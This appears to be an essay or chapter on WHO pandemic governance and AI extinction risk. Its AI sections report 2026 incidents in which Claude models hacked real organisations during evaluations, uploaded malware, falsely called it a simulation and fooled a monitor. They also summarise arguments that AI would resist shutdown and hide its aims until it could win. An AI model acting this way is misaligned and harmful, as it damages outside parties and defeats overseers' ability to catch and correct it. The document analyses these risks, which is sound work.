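| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | September 2025 |
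| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | still in force |

The WHO declared no new emergency in 2025. The one it declared in 2026 concerned Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. When the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared it on 17 May, Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two travellers from Congo had tested positive in the Ugandan capital. Earlier declarations had followed a meeting of the expert committee, but this time he convened the committee afterwards. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) told other countries not to close their borders, because such measures "have no basis in science" and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings. The emergency was still going on in late November, when the WHO (2026) updated its recommendations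 after the committee met again.

The criteria leave a lot of room for judgement. In West Africa in 2014, the WHO waited to declare an emergency until Ebola had killed more than 900 people and two infected American aid workers had flown home for treatment. In eastern Congo, the committee declined three times to recommend a declaration, once because it saw "no added benefit", which is not one of the criteria. It recommended one in July 2019, after a case appeared in Goma, a large city with an international airport. In 2022, Tedros declared mpox an emergency although nine of the fifteen committee members who gave a view were against it.

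### COVID-19 as a test of the system

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff noticed a report of pneumonia with no known cause in Wuhan, China. They asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. By then Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, but nobody published it until 11 January. The committee met on 22 and 23 January and was almost evenly divided. It met again on 30 January, and Tedros declared an emergency that day. The WHO then knew of fewer than a hundred cases and no deaths outside China.

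An independent panel led by two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, later concluded that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, could have declared COVID-19 an international emergency a week earlier than he did. The panel was much more critical of governments, most of which waited to see what would happen after the declaration. It called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations.

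Many governments quickly restricted travel, against the WHO's advice. The United States announced on 31 January that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. In February a group of international lawyers wrote in *The Lancet* that many such restrictions broke the Regulations, and that most of the governments imposing them had not reported them to the WHO. By late April every destination that the UN's tourism agency tracked had some travel restriction.

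The advice was partly right. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in a 2020 modelling study in *Science* that even a 90% cut in travel to and from China would only modestly slow the epidemic unless people also reduced transmission within their communities. But the advice was wrong for some countries. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020, eliminated the virus at home, and had fewer deaths than normal over the next two years.

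Governments have reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO. This is certainly too low, because many countries tested few people and some did not count deaths reliably even before the pandemic. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, are a better measure. They include people who died because hospitals were full, though estimating them requires modelling where records are poor. *Post-pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024) cites the WHO's estimate of almost 15 million excess deaths, which covers only 2020 and 2021, when governments reported about 5.4 million deaths. That is about 20,000 excess deaths a day, so on average the pandemic killed more people every two days than terrorists killed in all of 2014.

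### The amended Regulations

In March 2021 more than two dozen leaders, including those of Britain, France and Germany, called for a pandemic treaty and compared the moment to the founding of the UN after two world wars. The United States preferred to amend the Regulations and proposed changes in January 2022, and governments decided to pursue both the treaty and the amendments.

They submitted more than 300 amendments to the Regulations and adopted a much shorter set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The best-known change is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It requires a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

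- It has spread widely within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It needs rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. If a future outbreak does, the director-general will declare one through the same procedure used for a public health emergency of international concern, and will issue the same non-binding advice. Governments rejected a lower level of alert that would have let the WHO issue recommendations earlier. They also created a committee to oversee how countries apply the International Health Regulations, but made it "non-punitive", a term also used in the Paris Agreement.

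Some changes do slightly expand the WHO's duties. Under the old rules, it could share what it knew about an outbreak if the affected government refused its help. Now it should do so if the risk is large enough, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). It must also help countries obtain vaccines and medicines during an emergency. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) welcomes this duty but notes that the WHO has limited authority to carry it out. For example, the WHO cannot order a manufacturer to sell or a government to let a shipment leave.

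The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in the eleven countries that had rejected them by the deadline. Seven of these, including Germany, Canada and Brazil, said they only needed time for their parliaments to approve the changes. The United States, Argentina, Israel and Italy seem to have had political reasons, although an earlier American government had started the reform.

### The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025

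The treaty took longer, and negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2024. A committee of WHO members approved the text a year later by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Russia, Italy, Israel and Iran. The United States did not take part. The full assembly adopted the treaty the next day, 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement explicitly denies the WHO any power to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, or to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or bans on travellers. Treaties rarely list so precisely what an organisation may not do.

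The main bargain in the treaty is to exchange virus samples for a share of the vaccines and other products. Poorer countries share samples and genetic data that companies need to develop vaccines, but in 2021 rich countries bought most of the early doses. COVAX, the international programme for distributing vaccines, had hoped to supply about 2 billion doses that year and delivered less than half. Under the new system, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produced during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

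Governments put the details into an annex, which they have not finished. They missed their May 2026 target, and in July the WHO (2026) reported that they needed more time. Ramakrishnan (2026) describes the September round in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Negotiators were still discussing which viruses the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. They reached no consensus, although delegations said their positions were getting closer.

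After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported substantial progress on access to viruses and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). As of late 2026 the treaty binds no country, because none can sign or ratify it until the assembly adopts the annex, and it will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

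### The American withdrawal and the sovereignty campaign

President Trump first gave notice of leaving the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of mishandling the pandemic and favouring China. President Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. It had been the WHO's largest funder, and the WHO cut more than a fifth of its planned budget and many of its staff. Argentina announced that it would leave too.

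By then a popular campaign against the treaty had been running for years in several countries. Its supporters claimed the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns and vaccinations. In Britain more than 150,000 people signed a petition for a referendum on it. Elon Musk wrote in March 2023 that countries should not cede authority to the WHO, and Tedros replied that they were not doing so. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators asked Biden to withdraw his support for the treaty. It was put to a vote in 2025 only because Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, insisted on one.

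The campaign's main claim was false. No draft of the treaty would have let the WHO lock down a country, and since 2005 the Regulations have recognised each state's "sovereign right" to make its own health laws. But the critics had some reason for concern about the Regulations. The 300 or so proposed amendments included deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of the WHO's recommendations and having governments undertake to follow them. The WHO's own expert reviewers advised against these changes, and governments dropped them.

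A more careful version of the objection is that advice can have force without being law. A government that ignores the WHO, especially in a small country, may face trouble from its courts, its newspapers or the countries it borrows from. A single official, whom voters did not choose, decides when an emergency begins, and no court reviews the decision. This is a fair criticism, and the mpox decision of 2022 shows that the expert committee does little to constrain that official. But the official can only give advice, which expires in three months. The Security Council's rules on terrorism have provoked much less public opposition, although they are permanent.

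### Whether the WHO should have had more power

Supporters of a stronger WHO say that governments' concern for sovereignty has left it too weak to do its job. If infections double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. Yet the WHO could not make China publish the virus's genome in early January 2020 or let foreign investigators into Wuhan. In recordings that the Associated Press later obtained, WHO officials complained privately that China was withholding data, while their organisation praised China in public. They were afraid of losing the little access they had. The independent panel wanted the WHO to be able to investigate outbreaks on the spot at short notice and publish its findings without a government's approval, but governments have not agreed to either power.

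In July 2026, with several outbreaks under way, Tedros argued that no country can fight such threats alone, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026). New Zealand came close to fighting COVID-19 alone for almost two years, but it is a remote island country, and it needed vaccines made elsewhere to reopen safely.

Defenders of national discretion point to the WHO's own mistakes. It stated in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and until June it advised against masks for healthy people in general. Scientists disagreed about both questions, so the mistakes were understandable, but binding advice would have imposed them on everyone. Because governments could choose, some tried masks early, and others could learn from the results. Sweden kept its primary schools open and ended up with fewer excess deaths than most of Europe.

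Restrictions also caused more hardship in some countries than in others. A German office worker could stay at home on full pay. India's government locked down the country in March 2020 with four hours' notice, and many migrant labourers, who had lost their wages and had no transport, walked hundreds of kilometres to their villages. Uganda, where about half the population is under 18 and so at low risk from the virus, closed its schools for most of two years. These examples show why one policy would not have suited every country, but also that national governments can make very bad decisions without the WHO's involvement.

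I think the two sides are mostly talking about different powers. A single government that hides an outbreak endangers all the others, so there is a strong case for requiring every state to report outbreaks, share data and admit inspectors, even when nobody knows which policy works best. Once a virus is everywhere, a country that handles it badly mainly harms its own people, so the case for overruling it is much weaker. Governments were right to keep control over lockdowns and vaccination, but they have also refused inspections. In 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second investigation into the origins of COVID-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

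### Disaster as a route to global control

COVID-19 was close to an ideal test of whether a disaster would produce stronger global institutions, as many of their supporters expect. The harm reached every country, nobody could reasonably deny it for long, and powerful people were affected too. Boris Johnson spent three nights in intensive care in April 2020, and Donald Trump went to hospital that October. The pandemic led to a new term for the worst outbreaks, a committee with no power to impose penalties, and a treaty that is not yet in force.

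*The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) is more hopeful. It takes the revision as a sign that governments can still agree, and suggests that the changes could gradually improve countries' ability to respond. This view is reasonable, especially since governments reached agreement during a war in Europe and open hostility between the United States and China. But although they agreed to cooperate, they gave the WHO almost no new control over themselves.

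Governments gave the WHO more new authority in response to SARS, which killed fewer than 800 people, than in response to COVID-19, which killed almost 20,000 times as many. One reason is that officials had been revising the Regulations since 1995, so a plan was ready when SARS arrived, as one had been in Paris in 1919 and after Rana Plaza. No comparable plan for a stronger WHO existed in 2020. The two most powerful countries were also blaming each other for the virus, and Sears attributes such failures to this kind of rivalry. By the end of the first year, rich countries had vaccines and could see a way out of the pandemic without giving up any power.

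COVID-19 alone cannot settle the question, because it killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and a disease that killed a third might frighten governments into accepting inspectors. But governments are busiest with their own hospitals and borders when fear is highest, and they negotiate after it has faded. One of the Pandemic Agreement's architects warned in September 2026 about the effects of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). If negotiators meet their new deadline, the annex will arrive more than seven years after the emergency began.

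## AI extinction risk measured against the other threats

In 1946, campaigners for stronger global institutions could point to Hiroshima. Later campaigners could point to the hole in the ozone layer after 1985 and to overcrowded hospitals in 2020. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction have no earlier case to point to, so they have to argue from how the technology works and from much smaller failures. They also have to persuade governments in advance, because nobody would survive an extinction to respond to it.

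### From capable machines to the death of everyone

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for research that modern AI depends on, also signed. The statement included no probability, mechanism or remedy, which probably helps explain why so many people agreed to it.

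Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost all mental work. That includes AI research, so progress could speed up sharply once they succeed.
2. Developers don't write such a system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well in training, and a system can score well while aiming at something they never intended.
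3. Whatever its aim, the system has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing it, because either would keep it from succeeding.
4. A capable system would expect to lose an early fight, so it has a reason to behave well until it can win.
5. Once it can win, people can no longer correct the mistake. They die because they are in the way, or because the system uses the planet's land and energy for something else.

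There are many small examples of the second step. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. In another case, researchers trained a model on a video game that it won by reaching a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the model still played skilfully but kept heading right. These failures did little damage because people could shut the systems down or retrain them. The third and fourth steps are reasons to think this may not always work.

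Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superhuman system with anything like current methods. Hinton and Bengio accept much of the reasoning but are less sure of the outcome. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, says he knows of almost no case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, except a baby controlling its mother. Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that pursue goals. In 2025 he founded the laboratory LawZero to develop AI that explains and predicts things without acting on its own.

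People could also use AI to cause extinction deliberately, for instance by designing a pathogen. This scenario resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes", and it doesn't require a machine with aims of its own.

### How AI fares on the six questions

The threat of extinction from AI resembles that of the atomic bomb more than the other threats. Borders would not stop it, because a system that escaped human control in one country could copy itself to computers in others. Extinction would also kill ministers and company heads, unlike a sweatshop fire.

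Delay could also rule out a remedy more completely for AI than for climate change. A government that cuts its emissions ten years late still prevents some of the warming. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at building a system able to overpower it. Engineers learned to make aircraft safe by studying crashes, but on their account nobody would survive the first AI failure to learn from it. The argument is weaker if serious but survivable failures come first. Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, disagreed about this, and some expected such failures to prompt protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

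One holdout may be enough to cause the catastrophe, as in the earlier example of ten developers. The others might be able to contain the holdout's system with their own AI, but only if that AI was at least as capable and followed their instructions.

Advanced AI also depends on physical equipment that an authority could control. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips, but the same chips can be used for harmless or dangerous purposes, as uranium plants can. A finished model is a computer file, and copying it is far easier than building a second enrichment plant, so control would have to begin before or during training.

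The remaining question is whether governments accept the evidence. Most of the dispute about AI extinction risk is about this.

### What experts and forecasters estimate

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 1,300 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a similar question. Their answers were far higher, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

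The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about AI.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power, no date | 5% |
| Harvard audience before the event | The same, if AI development continues unimpeded | between 40% and 60% |
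| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

Only the 2022 tournament figures are about extinction alone. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would be the worst disaster in history but would still leave more than 7 billion people alive. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which $100 billion in damage could meet. Its experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030.

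Well-known individuals' estimates of the probability of doom differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10 to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. It warns that many such estimates have no time limit and define doom differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which doesn't have to mean extinction.

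The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament and found that specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well, so past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe. Small differences in wording can also change the answers, as Shulman and Thornley note of an earlier survey of AI researchers. The estimates show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but not that its probability is 5% rather than 0.5%.

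Forecasters also disagree about how soon it could happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in spring 2026 when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Those dates would leave time for negotiations as slow as the WHO's, but many people at AI companies expect it much sooner.

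### The break-ins of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the computer systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case. In each case, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

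In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register an account with PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. After trying and failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then uploaded a malicious program, which 15 systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that all this was a simulation, despite plain signs that it was not.

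Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack, because the company shared its name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic reran that transcript from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by chance.

These cases strongly support one part of the extinction argument, that a capable system may do serious harm its developers did not want simply because the harm helps with its task. They also show that tests can miss this behaviour. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. When it later ran one of its new monitoring tools on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's claims about a simulation led the tool to conclude that nothing was wrong. In a recreated version of the exercise,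 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Some tried to abandon the task, which is the opposite of resisting shutdown. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, which does bear on concealment. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has given METR, a research organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, wide access for an independent investigation.

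The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A faulty connection therefore cannot explain this incident.

### Doubts inside and outside the laboratories

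Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument relies on a chain of claims, including that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

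In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review does not support the idea that existing models could kill everyone. But if people are safe because the models have limited abilities, that protection will weaken as the models improve.

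A second review concerned the first step of the extinction argument, in which AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The atomic talks of 1946 faced a similar problem with inspection.

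In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed anyone could safely release their companies' strongest internal models. Axios also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. The employees' doubts matter because they see evidence that the public doesn't, but a model can be unsafe to release without threatening extinction, for example because it would help criminals break into banks. Some of the insiders also thought the problem was fixable. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which is correct if the fear is that the model will escape.

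### Objections to the extinction argument

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that artificial general intelligence is a myth. In his view, people who fear it make three mistakes. They imagine that a machine's intelligence can become unlimited in scope, although real systems do the particular things people build and train them to do. They attribute desires and a will to survive to machines that have neither. And they assume that superior calculation brings physical power, although computers depend on people for electricity, repairs and new parts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the second point. It suggests that describing machines in human terms may make speculative machine minds seem more vivid, but says the effect needs more research.

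The first two points don't refute the argument. A system could be dangerous if it were better than people at hacking, persuasion and biology, even if it were not intelligent in every way. It wouldn't need desires in the human sense either. Mythos 5 looked for money and an email address because they were useful for the exercise, whether or not it felt anything. Mueller's third objection is stronger: a system that killed everyone before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could pay or deceive people until robots replaced them. That is possible, but it would give people more time to notice. The objection therefore counts more against sudden extinction than against a gradual loss of control.

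Other critics accept that humanity could perish but doubt that one dramatic event will cause it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) treats existential risk as the product of a hazard, people's vulnerability to it and their exposure to it. For example, a cyberattack is a hazard, old software in hospitals and power stations makes a country vulnerable, and connecting that software to the internet exposes it. Many such weaknesses could combine to ruin a civilisation without any superintelligence. Liu, Lauta and Maas also worry that a tidy technical remedy, such as subsidising AI safety research, would give governments an excuse to ignore the other weaknesses.

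If Liu and colleagues are right, an authority that only inspected data centres would leave much of the danger in place, and national governments could do much of the work by repairing their own systems. But this adds to the extinction argument more than it refutes it, and they call dealing with superintelligence crucial. Their formula also fits an accident better than an intelligent opponent, which would search for any weakness left unrepaired.

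A third group of critics points out that there is no agreed probability of AI extinction and no past case from which to calculate one. Engineers can estimate the chance of a plane crash from past crashes. With AI, a forecaster has to guess when superhuman systems will arrive, whether they will have harmful aims and whether people could stop them. The philosopher Toby Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe, and got 10%. Someone who halved both guesses would get 2.5%, and no experiment could show which estimate was right.

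The lack of a past case is a poor reason for confidence, since nobody would be alive to record a human extinction. In reply to critics who dismissed the danger as hypothetical, *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes a similar legal argument that states are obliged to regulate AI by the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to prevent serious and irreversible harm. Many international lawyers would dispute that the principle binds states so widely. It also gives little guidance on how much states should do, because an unlimited fear of extinction could justify Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon or even a preventive war.

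AI could also bring great benefits, so the people it threatens want it too. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* thought that rapid progress could prevent more than a million deaths from disease and add ten years to life expectancy. Nobody expected comparable benefits from CFCs, and companies could replace them with other chemicals. A parent whose child has an incurable illness may reasonably see a pause in AI as the greater danger.

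The harm from delaying advanced AI depends on the size of its benefits. If it would save a million lives a year, a ten-year delay would lose 10 million lives, or about 0.12% of the people alive today. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the delay would lose 300 million lives and would have to cut the chance of extinction by almost 4 points. Developers may also be able to provide many of the medical benefits with specialised systems that pose little risk of taking over. The possible benefits are therefore a good reason to keep restrictions narrow, but a weaker reason to have none.

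### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that a minister who spends the week on superintelligence may have no time for biased hiring software. People who want better treatment for data workers, or who share Leo XIV's concern for human dignity, may have the same worry.

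Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news about AI catastrophes distracts ordinary readers from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on extinction and other catastrophes, one on present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

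The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not appear in the larger third experiment.

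This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that frightened readers stop caring about anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that it doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts ministers, regulators or research funds from other problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that extinction warnings have fed the hype and investment around AI, and finds it simpler to conclude that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. It accepts that such warnings can distract if they concern only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

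### How high the probability has to be

Shulman and Thornley propose a way to value prevention without counting future generations. American agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for safety or the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is about $7 million per life saved.

Their example is a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and they value it like this:

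- The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over that decade, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The programme therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. At a high discount rate of 7% a year for ten years, the value falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

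Only about $10 billion of this would go to AI safety and governance. Holding back AI could cost far more. Suppose a treaty to do so cost the United States 2% of its output, or about $6 trillion over ten years, and the danger was human extinction. By the same cautious method, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would save 3.3 million American lives on average, worth about $11.7 trillion after discounting. The treaty would therefore be worth its cost if it removed about half a percentage point of risk. A treaty that halved the risk would meet that test if the risk over the decade were at least 1%. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, a risk of about 0.4% would be enough.

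People can favour expensive measures without agreeing with Yudkowsky. A 5% chance of extinction within the next decade or two would easily justify this treaty. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would not, because it covers most of a century and comes to only about 0.05% per decade. Even at that level of risk, the $10 billion for safety and governance would be worth spending if it reduced the risk by a fiftieth.

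The calculation leaves out deaths from slower medical progress and the danger that a new authority would abuse its power. It also assumes that the treaty works. If the United States restrained its own companies while others carried on, it would bear most of the burden and remove little of the risk. Shulman and Thornley note that, on their cautious figures, a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries that shared the cost. For AI, the other countries would have to restrain their own development as well as share the cost.

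### A danger to humanity or a race between nations

Governments have mostly treated AI as a technology to acquire before their rivals do, which may be the most serious objection to the hope that fear of extinction will produce a global authority. Sears counted AI among the failed attempts at macrosecuritization, and much of what has happened since supports him.

For a short time, leaders spoke of a danger to everyone. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, repeated the one-sentence statement to the UN General Assembly. Four months later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos. But Druzin and colleagues found that neither the European Union's AI law nor the Council of Europe's AI treaty directly addressed extinction. In Copenhagen School terms, the speakers had made a securitizing move, but few governments had accepted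 it. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Even a strong government response can treat the danger as a national one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government used its export-control powers in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a rule may keep a dangerous tool from foreign hackers, but it does nothing to stop an American company from losing control of the model.

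Racing can also make the danger worse. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to go ahead. If ten equally well-meaning laboratories estimate the danger of a new system, some will guess too high and others too low, and the most optimistic will probably launch first. Rivalry therefore strengthens the case for a common authority, but it also makes one harder to create.

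An AI that nobody controls would protect no country, unlike nuclear weapons, so in principle the United States and China have a stronger shared interest in preventing it than they had in giving up their nuclear weapons. But every AI system that stays under control gives its owner better weapons, better intelligence and a richer economy. A government that wanted to stop just before the fatal system would have to identify it in advance, and METR doubts that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect even a higher level of risk.

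## AI control: what has been proposed and what governments have done

No developer can yet tell in advance which AI system would be the first that people could not stop. Anyone who takes the extinction claim seriously therefore has to favor stopping development earlier, which means controlling more ordinary work. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would stop development very early. Others have proposed letting development continue until tests show danger, or only requiring governments to report accidents.

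### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would have to prevent anyone from building it and ban work that brings it closer.

The United States and China would join first. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Members would accept five main kinds of control:

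- **Training.** The draft measures training by the number of arithmetical operations it takes. It bans anything above 10²⁴. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. Smaller projects need no permission.
- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each government would find every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory.
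- **Use.** People could keep running existing AI models. Inspectors would use cameras and power readings, and would repeat some of the declared work, to check that nobody was training a new one.
- **Research.** Members would ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.
- **People.** Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

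OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). That is about twenty times the treaty's limit. The treaty would therefore prohibit companies from repeating training runs they did years ago, although everyone could keep the resulting models.

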